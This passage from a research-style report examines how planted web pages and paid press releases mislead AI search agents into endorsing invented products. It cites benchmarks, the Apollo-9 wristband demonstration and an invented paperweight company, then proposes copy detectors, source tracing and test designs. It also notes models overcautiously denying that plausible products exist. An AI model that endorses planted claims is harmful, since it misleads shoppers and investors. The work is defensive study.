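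GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar products. The larger GPT-5.5 showed the same weakness, accepting 16 of 18 invented skills across OpenClaw and two other systems, while Claude accepted none.

A model could also have matched Claude's zero by refusing to recommend any unfamiliar name, because everything the planted pages promoted in the main experiment was invented. Claude wasn't that indiscriminate, as it made no false rejections in three clean questions about another agent system or eight about ordinary developer tools. The stakes also seem to have mattered. In low-risk versions of four OpenClaw questions, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude no longer denied that OpenClaw was legitimate, though it still failed to give a useful answer in three. These samples are small, but a company with a real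 new product could reasonably worry about the results.

### Noticing, checking and recovering

A newer benchmark tracks what agents do between searching and answering. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Apollo-9 wristband as its motivation. The researchers collected 72,039 real web pages and added 770 that promoted invented brands, about 1% of the total. Ten proprietary and open-source agents, which could search the collection and open pages, answered 120 shopping questions.

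The same false claim appeared in three forms. The first was a plain assertion, the second was part of a natural-looking guide or review, and the third came with ratings, certificates and user feedback. The number of planted pages stayed the same, so any difference came from how they presented the claim.

The benchmark's main measure counts only cases in which the agent actually saw a planted brand:

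fooled rate = cases in which the agent saw the brand and recommended it / cases in which the agent saw the brand

One study recorded whether an agent considered a planted brand, looked for outside evidence, and then dropped it. Agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as it appeared better corroborated. They recommended fewer planted brands when they searched and opened pages themselves than when they received all the material at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognising bad evidence. They may sometimes have avoided a planted product without realising that anything was wrong with it.

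Telling agents to be careful made them check more, but Bi and colleagues found that agents that had already adopted a planted brand rarely used those checks to correct themselves. Judging a defensive prompt by how many extra searches an agent runs would therefore overstate its benefit.

*SafeGEO* (2026), a study of recommendation agents, found that manipulation made planted pages more effective, while better writing alone did not. The promoted product reached the top three recommendations in 6.2% of cases without any optimisation, 4.6% after a truthful rewrite that tested the effect of better writing, and 63.4% on average across 22 manipulated versions.

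### From published to found

All of SearchGEO's success rates assume that the search engine has returned the planted pages. The researchers didn't have to get a page ranked, because their software put it in the list. For a real user, the chance of receiving a planted recommendation is roughly

P(endorsement) = P(planted pages appear) × P(endorsement | planted pages appear)

SearchGEO measures only how often agents give bad advice once planted pages appear in their search results. If planted pages appeared for one in 20 questions about a kind of product and succeeded 37.2% of the time, about 1.9% of the people who asked would get bad advice. For a product nobody else has written about, planted pages could appear nearly every time.

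*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested the effect of planting a short text in a single page of user-written content. Depending on the system, agents retrieved it in 57% to 76% of their runs on the topic and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. Agents can cite a text without endorsing it, however, and they already tended to visit this page, so a text planted on a new site would probably be retrieved and cited less often. Excluding all user-written content stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse, a drawback much like that of rejecting sound articles by mistake.

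### The Apollo-9 wristband

In a field test, real search systems have to find the planted pages. The best-known test is the Apollo-9 demonstration, which China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed on March 15, 2026, during its annual consumer rights programme. 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces the broadcaster's account. An industry insider working with the reporters bought GEO software online, entered the features of an invented wristband and used the software to write more than ten articles.

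In the demonstration, the software first published two articles on the insider's own social media accounts. Two hours later, the insider asked one chatbot what the Apollo-9 wristband was like. Using an article that the insider had published that morning, the chatbot repeated the invented features, including "black hole-level" battery life, and concluded that the wristband suited older users and health enthusiasts.

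The insider then published 11 more articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". After that, two chatbots recommended the wristband near the top of their lists when asked for a smart health wristband. Cheng (2026) combines these stages in the China Daily report *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* and writes that both chatbots recommended the product within hours.

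The second stage is more worrying because the question didn't name the Apollo-9. A general question about health wristbands should have returned plenty of genuine reviews, yet the invented product still got through.

Because the wristband did not exist, the chatbots could have learned about it only from the planted articles. The demonstration therefore shows quite well that the articles caused the chatbots' answers, but not how often this happens. CCTV didn't name the chatbots or report how many were tried, how often the questions were repeated, or how many answers left the wristband out. The two chatbots that failed could have been the only ones tried, or two of 20. The demonstration also can't show whether the number of articles, their variety or the sites they appeared on affected the result, because it didn't vary these separately.

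The answers carried no advertising label either. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* quotes the law professor Xie Yongjiang, who considers such content a form of "stealth advertising". ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's "core reasoning capability", according to Cheng. Alibaba's statement does not rule out that Qwen's search could return planted articles, since a model can reason correctly from false evidence.

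A day after the broadcast, most chatbots had corrected their answers, but some users still received recommendations for the wristband. The blogger aritang attributes the correction to news coverage, which had replaced the planted articles as the main material on the Apollo-9. The same blog mentions a video creator who reportedly repeated the trick the next day with another invented product. If that is right, the chatbots corrected their answers about the wristband without getting better at recognizing other fake products.

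### China's response

China had no rules specifically for GEO when the programme aired, but GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an overview by advertising lawyers, explains that existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already cover much fabricated promotion.

Competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a company can break the law by inventing a ranking or an expert review even if no AI system repeats it. They consider it legal for a company to promote true, checkable information as often as it likes. They find it harder to judge statements that aren't plainly false but together mislead through selection and repetition. HealthyCareMaster's use of real figures from a study of a different device is similarly hard to judge.

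陈 and 朱 also warn that a single AI answer can't prove what a campaign achieved, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. They recommend repeated tests at different times, along with records of what the company published and when, a standard that CCTV's demonstration would not meet.

In April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against AI abuses, including "data poisoning". By July it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million pieces of content, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign also covered unregistered models and missing labels on AI-generated content, so these totals don't show how much planted promotion was removed. The regulator said the next phase would concentrate on false information, impersonation and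 paid posting, among other problems. 南方网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported on that phase in September.

China has since adopted voluntary standards for the GEO industry. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes rules on how to measure visibility in AI answers and on vendors' contracts, pricing and manipulation. Because the rules are voluntary, they will presumably have the least effect on the vendors who caused the scandal.

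The trade seems to have continued despite the publicity. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that some firms had stopped offering to influence models' answers and now offered to improve how accurately models understood a brand. Makers of health products were among the keener customers, because their margins are high and standards in the industry are immature. Vendors typically ask a chatbot about the client before and after a campaign, and treat the brand's appearance in the later answer as proof that the campaign worked. With a real brand, a change in the chatbot or unrelated news about the client could also explain the appearance.

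The campaign also has a political side. China Media Project points out that officials had been warning about "poisoned" AI before the broadcast, partly because they feared foreign ideological influence. It argues that real harm to consumers can help justify controls that go too far. An agent limited to government-approved sources might be better protected from articles about invented wristbands, but it would also repeat whatever that government wanted it to say.

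### An invented paperweight company

Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, ran a more detailed field test. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Makosiewicz asked eight AI products 56 questions. The products included ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Many questions contained a false premise, such as a celebrity endorsement that never happened.

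At first only the company's own site was online. Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ that denied various rumours. She also published three false stories about the company on a blog, Reddit and Medium. The stories contradicted both the FAQ and one another.

Gemini and Perplexity repeated false details in about 37% to 39% of their answers, while the two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7%. The Medium story was especially persuasive. It was a fake investigation that debunked some obvious falsehoods from the other stories and added new falsehoods. Gemini's earlier answers had questioned whether the company existed, but after this story they named its founder and described its premises in Portland.

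The first round provides a rough baseline, which CCTV's demonstration lacked. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions before the false stories existed, partly because it confused Xarumei with the electronics company Xiaomi. Some chatbots evidently make things up about an obscure company even without false stories to draw on. But Makosiewicz published the official page and the false stories together, so the second round doesn't show their separate effects.

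Which chatbot weighed the sources best is also debatable. Makosiewicz treats the official page as the truth and praises ChatGPT for citing it in 84% of answers. But an agent can't know that a company is honest about its own lawsuits or defective products, and a real investigation would often be more credible than the company's denial. The Medium story deserved little weight because no other source supported its details. An ideal answer would probably have reported both the company's denial and the unconfirmed allegation, attributing each to its source.

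Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated none of the false stories because it kept answering that the company didn't exist. This was correct, but the model had apparently ignored a working website and might have given the same answer about a genuine small business.

In the article, Ahrefs recommends that companies monitor AI products' answers about them and publish detailed official pages, and it promotes its own tool for the monitoring. Ahrefs therefore had a reason to emphasise how easily the chatbots failed, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

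Field tests of planted text don't always succeed. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. Failed attempts are less newsworthy, so the well-known cases probably exaggerate how easy it is to get planted text into an answer.

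A study by Podqi avoids that bias by counting real shopping answers. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, as Landymore (2026) describes in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky shops, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The study covered shops rather than planted articles, but it suggests that chatbots often endorse a bad source once it gets into an answer.

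### Investors and company earnings

Some vendors now sell the same service for financial news. Caixin Global reports that listed companies, their PR firms and GEO vendors meet before earnings announcements to influence chatbots' answers to investors. The vendors check how AI products answer likely questions, then publish material that supports the company's preferred account. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. Some clients also pay them to spread damaging claims about competitors.

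Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI product about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. The report cites no test of this claim, which would be hard to verify because a vendor can't see most investors' conversations.

Caixin Global also cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to distort a model's output. That research concerns documents in training data, so it doesn't show how many articles a vendor would need to place in search results.

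Campaigns against competitors could make an agent unfairly reject a good product, and discounting promotional text would not prevent this. The agent would have to ask who benefits from criticism as well as from praise. When either makes claims about earnings, at least, the agent can check them against the company's official accounts, where a false figure carries legal liability.

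## How an agent can trace a claim to its origin

Official accounts give an agent something to check an earnings claim against. For most other claims in press releases, it has to find out for itself who made the claim and whether anyone else has evidence for it. It can do this in five steps:

1. Read the top and bottom of the page for a label, a place and date, a distributor's credit and a contact person.
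2. Search for a distinctive sentence to find other copies and, if possible, the earliest one.
3. Open the report or study behind the claim.
4. Look for someone who gathered evidence separately.
5. Write the claim with its speaker named, and describe any independent evidence or say that the search found none.

Tracing every citation in a report with 100 citations could take several hundred extra searches and page visits. It makes more sense to trace only the claims the answer depends on, especially when the speaker stands to gain from the claim.

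### Tracing a Muck Rack release

Suppose a user asks whether news coverage affects what AI chatbots say about a company. A search finds a page on the website of the National Law Review, a US legal publication, where Muck Rack (2025) says it "unequivocally" does. The page is labeled "Press Release" and dated July 23, 2025. The text opens with a place, a date and "(GLOBE NEWSWIRE)", and the contact listed at the end is Muck Rack's vice-president of communications. Muck Rack therefore wrote the text and GlobeNewswire distributed it, but the page doesn't show whether the National Law Review was paid.

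A search for the release's opening sentence finds copies that have lost some of these signs. Muck Rack's text on the Mammoth Times subdomain still has the GlobeNewswire credit and the contact, but not the "Press Release" label. MarTech Series, a marketing trade site, cut the credit, the contact and the description of the method. It names GlobeNewswire only at the foot of the page, where readers would expect a note about the author. An agent starting from this page could recover the missing details from the other two. Copies don't confirm a claim, but comparing them can help identify who made it, because sites remove different parts.

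Both dated copies have the same date, so it doesn't show which copy came first. This matters little here because the credit already identifies the distributor. Finding the earliest copy matters more when no copy names an issuer, or when somebody might have forged the release, as in the Walmart and litecoin case.

The next step is to open the report behind the release, where the evidence is weaker than "unequivocally" suggests. In its executive summary, Muck Rack says that answers changed drastically when it switched the models' web search on or off. This shows that search results affect answers, but not how much of the effect comes from news coverage, because switching off search also removes Wikipedia, government pages and companies' own sites. A proper test would remove only the news articles. By May 2026, Muck Rack was going further and telling marketers that a brand missing from the media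 coverage AI reads would also be missing from AI's answers.

Muck Rack also says in the release that AI relies heavily on "earned media", but doesn't explain there how much the term includes besides press coverage. Axios published a breakdown of the links, which Price (2025) quotes in *Axios*, a post on a library news site. Blogs and similar content from outside companies made up 37%, journalism 27%, and government and NGO sites 9%. If earned media includes everything except companies' own content, marketing and press releases, it totals 88%, close to the "about 89%" that Muck Rack gave for July in its December edition. Journalism would then be less than a third of earned media, and corporate blogs would be the largest part.

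The release implies a different share for earned media, roughly 81% of all links, because it puts earned media at 85% of unpaid links and unpaid links at more than 95% of the total. Muck Rack reports in the December edition that the share fell from 89% to 82%, but it didn't fall if July's figure was 81%. The December slides also contain leftover drafting notes, including "Numbers subject to slight tweaks", so an agent should look for a later version before relying on them.

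Counting articles could make the release look well supported. Ground News' *Muck Rack Study* (2025), a page that groups coverage of one story, lists six articles, including the release itself and the library post that quotes Axios. The chart in Axios (2025) credits its data to Muck Rack. PR Daily's *These are the sources that feed AI search* adds an interview with Muck Rack's senior director of data, Matt Dzugan. It also gives some new details from Muck Rack's data, such as journalism's share of links rising to 49% when a question called for recent information.

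Axios and PR Daily also seem to share a mistake. Both report that Muck Rack ran more than a million prompts, but the release mentions hundreds of thousands of prompts and the report mentions over a million *links*. A shared mistake is good evidence that two articles have a common origin, because reporters working separately would rarely make the same one.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed citations independently of Muck Rack, using 24,069 conversations that real users had with AI search models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news sites, a third of Muck Rack's figure. The two studies used different questions and models, and Yang counted only sites on a list of known news outlets, so the difference doesn't prove that Muck Rack miscounted. Still, Yang had no PR software to sell, and published the code so others could repeat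 the count.

Yang didn't test whether news coverage changes answers, so the agent still has no independent support for the claim it set out to check. It could write: "Muck Rack, which sells software to PR teams, says news coverage changes AI answers. Its test switched all web search on and off, and I found no independent test of news coverage alone." If the user also wanted to know how often AI cites journalism, the agent could give both the 27% and 9% figures and explain why they differ. It should add that both are from 2025, because what models cite can change within months.

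Most traces will be harder than this one, where Muck Rack left its name on the release and an academic happened to have studied a related question. An agent looking for independent evidence about a new smart ring will often find nothing. It should say so without implying that the ring doesn't work, since it may be that nobody has tested it.

### Matching copies by their wording

Software can link copies before a model reads them. The detector that Metales and colleagues built takes the first 2,000 characters of each article and lists every run of five consecutive words. It then compares two articles by their Jaccard similarity:

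J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two articles is the number of distinct five-word runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Comparing every pair of articles in full would take too long, so the software uses MinHash, which reduces each article's set of runs to 64 numbers and estimates the similarity from those. The software links articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity is at least 0.6, and joins the linked articles into copy chains.

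Among 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, the detector linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and was missing many of the near-copies. Of the 12,243 chains of linked articles, 7,550 covered two outlets and only 165 covered more than ten.

In 27 of the 150 linked pairs that the researchers examined, the detector had linked unrelated articles because they shared standard text, such as a login notice. Deleting lines that occurred in many articles left three false matches among 119 pairs, but the detector then missed seven genuine copies. An agent that used the detector without deleting those lines could mistake two separate reviews for one because both sites had the same paywall message.

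Word matching works well on reprints. It caught 92% of 200 articles that Metales and colleagues had edited the way a client newspaper might, and it would probably catch MarTech Series' copy of the Muck Rack release, which keeps most of the original opening. But when they had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite the same 200 articles, the detector caught none of the 600 rewrites. Changing every fifth word leaves no five-word run to match, and a model's paraphrase changes much more than that.

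### Comparing names and figures

A rewrite changes most of the words but usually keeps the names, dates and amounts. Metales and colleagues therefore built a second detector that measures how many of these details are new. For an earlier report *o* and a later report *r*, the novelty score is

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

E(r) is the set of names, dates, figures and quoted passages in the first 2,500 characters of the later report. E(r) \ E(o) is the set of those items missing from the earlier report. If E(r) has 20 items and four are new, the later report's score is 4/20, or 0.2. The software treats any score below 0.4 as a sign of copying.

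| Later report | Share that the detector treated as copies |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details added | 74% |
| Ordinary article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

A randomly chosen AI rewrite would score lower than a randomly chosen independent report 98% to 99% of the time. The quoted passages added nothing to this result, so a simpler version could leave them out.

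The 17% matters more for press releases. It comes from 63 pairs of differently worded articles that shared a source, such as one agency story or one interview. Journalists who rework a text usually add names and figures, which makes the result look like separate reporting. PR Daily's article would probably pass as independent of Muck Rack's release because it adds Dzugan's name and remarks, along with several new percentages. Word matching ranked these pairs better, since some journalists keep long passages from the original, but it would need a threshold much lower than 0.6 to catch them.

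The novelty score also doesn't measure what a report says about the names in it. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same name, so a short rebuttal could score as a copy of the release it disputes. If the software kept only the earliest report in each chain, the agent would see the release but not the rebuttal. An agent's software should therefore keep later reports available, or at least check them for disagreement before removing them.

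### Showing a model one report per copy chain

When told in a note that several reports had one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims along with false ones. An agent can avoid the need for such a note by removing the copies. To test this, Metales and colleagues inserted true and false one-sentence claims into 15,084 real news articles. Each false claim appeared in a chain of reprints, in a set of AI rewrites, or in two articles that agreed without copying each other. Phi4 and Llama 3.2 then judged the claims using either all the reports (up to ten) or only the earliest report in each chain that the two detectors had found.

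| Claims that the model accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

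The improvement in the first row is partly circular because the researchers had used the same word-matching detector to find those reprints. The results for AI rewrites don't have this problem. In every case, the models read only the outlet's name and the claim, so an agent that reads full pages might respond differently.

Phi4 lost very little from filtering. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate for true claims fell by ten percentage points, or nearly a third, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. But when the lies appeared in reprints, filtering also cut the false share of the claims it accepted from 36% to 9%.

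A simulation with four models gave smaller improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of copied lies fell from 63% to 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 65%, while no model's acceptance of true claims fell by more than 4.2 points. Flash improved least because it tended to accept a claim even from a single report. Filtering has the same limit with paid releases, since it can reduce ten copies of HealthyCareMaster's release to one, but the agent still has to decide how much weight to give it.

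Some developers might prefer a simpler rule, such as accepting a claim once two separate chains have reported it. The simulation shows why this is risky. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten copies slips through and counts as a second source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

With 30 copies, the chance would be 92%, so a seller could beat the rule by paying for wider distribution. The rule also rejected half of the true claims in the simulation, because only one chain had reported them.

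The formula assumes that the detector misses each copy independently, which was too pessimistic for AI rewrites. When the researchers made ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, at least one rewrite escaped the novelty test for 15% of the articles, whereas independent misses would have produced 46%. When the rewrites included invented details, at least one escaped for 50% of the articles.

Neither detector helps when several texts promote the same product without copying one another. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable to this kind of apparent agreement. To link a paid article, a customer review and a forum post, an agent would need evidence from outside the texts, such as a shared owner, accounts created on the same day or publication within a few hours.

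### Ratings of whole sites

An agent could also look up a site's reliability rating. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. According to Pew Research Center, the company is launching a chatbot that uses news only from sites it rates as reliable. Such ratings deserve some trust. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's ratings and those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a separate group that relies on volunteers.

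A site's rating mostly describes its newsroom, and a paid release never went through the newsroom. Suppose a newspaper's site publishes 950 of its own articles and 50 paid releases in a month. If the main claims hold up in 96% of the articles and 60% of the releases, the site's average is about 94%. An agent that applied that average to one of the releases would trust it far too much. NewsGuard checks whether sites label their advertising clearly, but this is worth only 7.5 of the 100 points, so a site that failed only that check would still score 92.5.

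Some newspapers state that they don't vouch for these pages. Notified (2026) announced a tool that helps companies write press releases that AI systems will cite. The announcement appeared on a subdomain of the Observer-Reporter, a Pennsylvania newspaper, below a notice that calls it "third-party content" and disclaims any guarantee of its accuracy. An agent that judged the release by the newspaper's reliability rating would credit it with an accuracy that the newspaper doesn't guarantee.

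Google faces the same problem in ranking search results. Its policy on "site reputation abuse", announced in March 2024, prohibits publishing third-party pages on an established site to exploit that site's ranking. In November 2024 Google added that the practice breaks the rule even if the site's owner is involved in producing the pages. It also said its systems can treat a section as a separate site if it is very different from the rest of the site. Agents should do the same with a newspaper's "markets" or "business" subdomain.

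The policy has gaps from an agent's point of view. It makes exceptions for the sites of press release services and for advertorials that a publication promotes to its own readers. It also governs ranking rather than accuracy, so an agent can still find a demoted page when few other pages mention the product. The policy may also hurt honest publishers, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's demotions interfere with legitimate ways for publishers to earn money.

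Ratings also leave most of the web uncovered. In Yang's data, an existing set of quality ratings covered about 81% of the citations to news sites, but news sites received only 9% of all citations, so only about 7% of all citations went to rated news sites. An agent that refused to use unrated sites would reject many good sources, including most small companies' own pages.

AI can extend ratings to new sites, but not by relying on its memory. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate 60 sites as low, medium or high in credibility, and it was right 56% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Half of the sites were new, and the rest were represented only by recent articles. The researchers' own system got 92% right without seeing the sites' names. It had Llama 3.3 check articles for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and then combined the results with a weight for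 each article's age:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

With this formula, one mistake can decide the rating of a site with few articles. One site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The newest had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it supplied 71% of the total weight. Llama misjudged that article, and the system rated the site too highly. The system made no mistakes on sites with at least eight articles.

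This method could rate a newspaper's feed-filled subdomain on the subdomain's own contents. However, the researchers didn't test it on subdomains, and it might well rate a release like HealthyCareMaster's as factual because the release's figures are accurate.

A written background check gives an agent more information than a score, such as who owns an outlet, how it makes money and which fact-checks it has failed. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) had eight models write such checks for 200 outlets, first from memory and then with 21,921 stored web documents. They compared the results with the checks on Media Bias/Fact Check. No model reproduced more than 30% of the facts, and the models got between 5% and 11% of the facts wrong. The documents raised the share of correct facts by at most three percentage points. The models included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku,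 so current ones may do better.

The checks were least useful for local newspapers, whose sites often carry paid releases. When Nichols and colleagues rated the checks by hand, 71% of those for local outlets scored at most 1 out of 3 for how much they revealed about the outlet's credibility. Mistral 7B wrote that the Jackson Sun, a Tennessee newspaper, had no public record of failing a fact-check. This may only mean that no fact-checker had ever looked, though it sounds like praise.

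For a paid release, the agent should research the issuer and the distributor as well as the outlet, because even a perfect background check on the Mammoth Times would teach it nothing about HealthyCareMaster. Spending a few minutes finding out what King Newswire is would have helped the person with diabetes more than learning the newspaper's whole history.

### Weighting sources by estimated reliability

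A retrieval system can also estimate how reliable its sources are by comparing their answers to the same questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang et al., 2024) describes a system that uses agreement among many sources to estimate each one's reliability, then takes a vote weighted by those estimates, so nobody has to rate the sources by hand.

If each question has two possible answers and the sources err independently, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is

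log(p / (1 − p))

A source's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better source would outweigh five of the weaker ones, whose weights add up to 2.03.

Copies can turn these estimates upside down. Suppose that ten sites republish one feed, which is right 60% of the time, and that three independent sites are each right 90% of the time. The ten copies always form the majority, so they agree with it every time. Each independent site agrees with the majority only when both are right or both are wrong:

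0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

A system that started by judging sites on how often they agree would conclude that the ten copies were perfectly reliable and that the three better sites were barely more reliable than a coin toss. It would need to remove the copies before estimating reliability. It should also estimate reliability for each author or issuer rather than for each web address. Otherwise, every release on a newspaper's site would get credit for the good record of the newspaper's reporters.

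### Developers' instructions and Wikipedia's rules

Developers can't rely on users to teach agents better sourcing, so they will probably have to improve it themselves. In 1,534 comparisons between two AI answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between the quality of the news sites and which answer the user preferred.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports a related problem. Testers noticed that early versions of its research agent consistently chose content farms over better sources that ranked lower in search, such as academic papers and personal blogs. Content farms are sites that produce large numbers of pages in order to rank well. Anthropic said that adding guidance on source quality to the agent's prompts helped, but it published no figures showing how much.

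Anthropic has also published example prompts for research agents, with a warning to look out for marketing language and for news aggregators in place of original sources. This is good advice for press releases, though the warning about marketing language would help less with HealthyCareMaster's, where the misleading part reads like a summary of a clinical study. Prompts in general have a mixed record. Telling models to think critically had almost no effect on how they responded to impossible statistics, and the defensive prompt in SearchGEO didn't protect Gemini 3 Flash from sources that cited one another.

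A developer could require the agent to fill in a short record before it uses an important claim, stating who wrote the text, who paid for it, where it first appeared and what evidence supports the claim. An empty field would at least show the agent what it didn't know. Filling in the record would take extra time for every claim, and the agent might fill the fields with guesses.

Under Wikipedia's guidance on reliable sources, a newspaper article that repeats a press release with minimal changes counts as the press release, and all copies of one news agency story count as a single source. An organisation's own statements can support claims about itself, provided that the claims aren't exceptional or unduly self-serving, don't concern anyone else, and leave no reasonable doubt about who made them. A Wikipedia editor could therefore cite HealthyCareMaster for the date it launched its ring, but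 not for how well the ring measures blood glucose.

Wikipedia's editors also rate parts of the same site separately. In their list of frequently discussed sources, they rate articles by Forbes staff as generally reliable and most posts by Forbes contributors as generally unreliable. This is more accurate than one rating for the whole site, but somebody has to know the difference and keep the list up to date. The editors settle many cases by discussion, which can take days, while an agent has to decide within seconds or minutes.

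Wikipedia's editors can also decide not to have an article about a product if nobody independent has written about it. But a person who asks an agent about that product still needs an answer, even if the agent can only report the maker's claim and say that it found no independent evidence.

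## How to test an agent's handling of paid news

A developer who gives an agent a copy detector or a sourcing rule needs to test whether its answers improve. A good test would mix planted false claims with true ones that look the same, and measure whether the agent can tell them apart. If the test only counted how often the agent repeats falsehoods, an agent that believed nothing it read would get a perfect score. No published benchmark appears to combine both kinds of claim for paid releases, though several contain parts of such a test.

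### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a tester invents a company, Pellimar, that sells a wristband. Every version of the test contains the same sentence: "The Pellimar band measures skin temperature to within 0.2 °C." The tester stores pages about the company and lets the agent search only those pages, so nothing false goes onto the public web. The pages vary in five ways.

| What varies | One version | Other version | Sensible response |
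|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Paid press release" above the text | No label | Name the issuer, and perhaps trust the claim slightly less |
| Host | A well-known newspaper's site | An unknown site | Ignore the host if the label shows that the newspaper didn't write the text |
| Issuer | Pellimar | A consumer group with nothing to sell | Trust the consumer group more |
| Other pages | Three copies of the release | Reports of three separate tests | Count the copies as one source |
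| Claim | True | False | Accept the true claim and reject the false one |

Combining these gives 2⁵ = 32 versions for each company. For each row of the table, the versions form 16 pairs that differ only in that row. If an agent repeatedly endorses the claim without the label but only attributes it to Pellimar with the label, the label caused the difference.

The agent also needs a way to check whether the claim is true, which the models in Metales and colleagues' tests lacked. The tester could add a public laboratory's record, which the agent would have to search for, showing the band's readings beside those of a reference thermometer. The two would differ by at most 0.2 °C in the true versions and by up to 0.9 °C in the false ones. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses records in this way. In one task, the agent must use certificates and delivery logs to work out which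 supplier met two conditions, while a trade-publication review names the wrong one.

A second set of companies should have no laboratory record, because new products usually have none. The best answer about them would attribute the claim to its issuer and say that the agent found no independent test.

Some of the 32 combinations are unnatural. Three honest tests would rarely all support a false claim, so the tester could use that combination to see how the agent reacts but leave it out of the accuracy scores. If half of the labelled claims and half of the unlabelled ones are true, the label carries no information about truth within the test, but payment is probably some reason for caution on the real web. The tester should therefore accept a small loss of trust when the label appears, and count it as a mistake only if the agent ignores the laboratory's record because of the label.

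The tester has to invent the companies because a model might answer questions about real ones from memory. In *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), search agents given only factually wrong documents still answered many Wikipedia-based questions correctly. Each round should also use new companies, since a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

But an agent that finds no trace of Pellimar in shops or company registers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't exist, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the invented paperweight maker. The collection therefore needs shop pages and a register entry in both the true and false versions. Writing all this takes a lot of work. *DRNOISE*, for example, includes 1,650 background records for 100 tasks.

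### What to measure

The two basic measures apply the same definition of endorsement to false and true claims:

false endorsement = false claims endorsed / false claims shown

true acceptance = true claims endorsed / true claims shown

gap = true acceptance − false endorsement

The gap shows how much the truth of a claim affects the agent's answer. Two other measures show whether the user can see where the claim came from:

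issuer naming = answers that name the issuer / answers that mention the claim

original citation = answers that cite the issuer's original / answers that cite the release or any copy

Calibration means that claims to which an agent gives a 70% chance turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to separate true claims from false ones:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

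Here pᵢ is the probability the agent gives to claim *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The tester would ask for the probability after the agent has written its answer, so that the question cannot affect the answer.

The table shows invented results for four agents, each tested on 100 true and 100 false claims with a laboratory record available. The first agent gives every claim a probability of 5%, the second 95% and the third 50%. The fourth gives 90% to the claims it endorses and 20% to the rest.

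| Agent | False claims endorsed | True claims accepted | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
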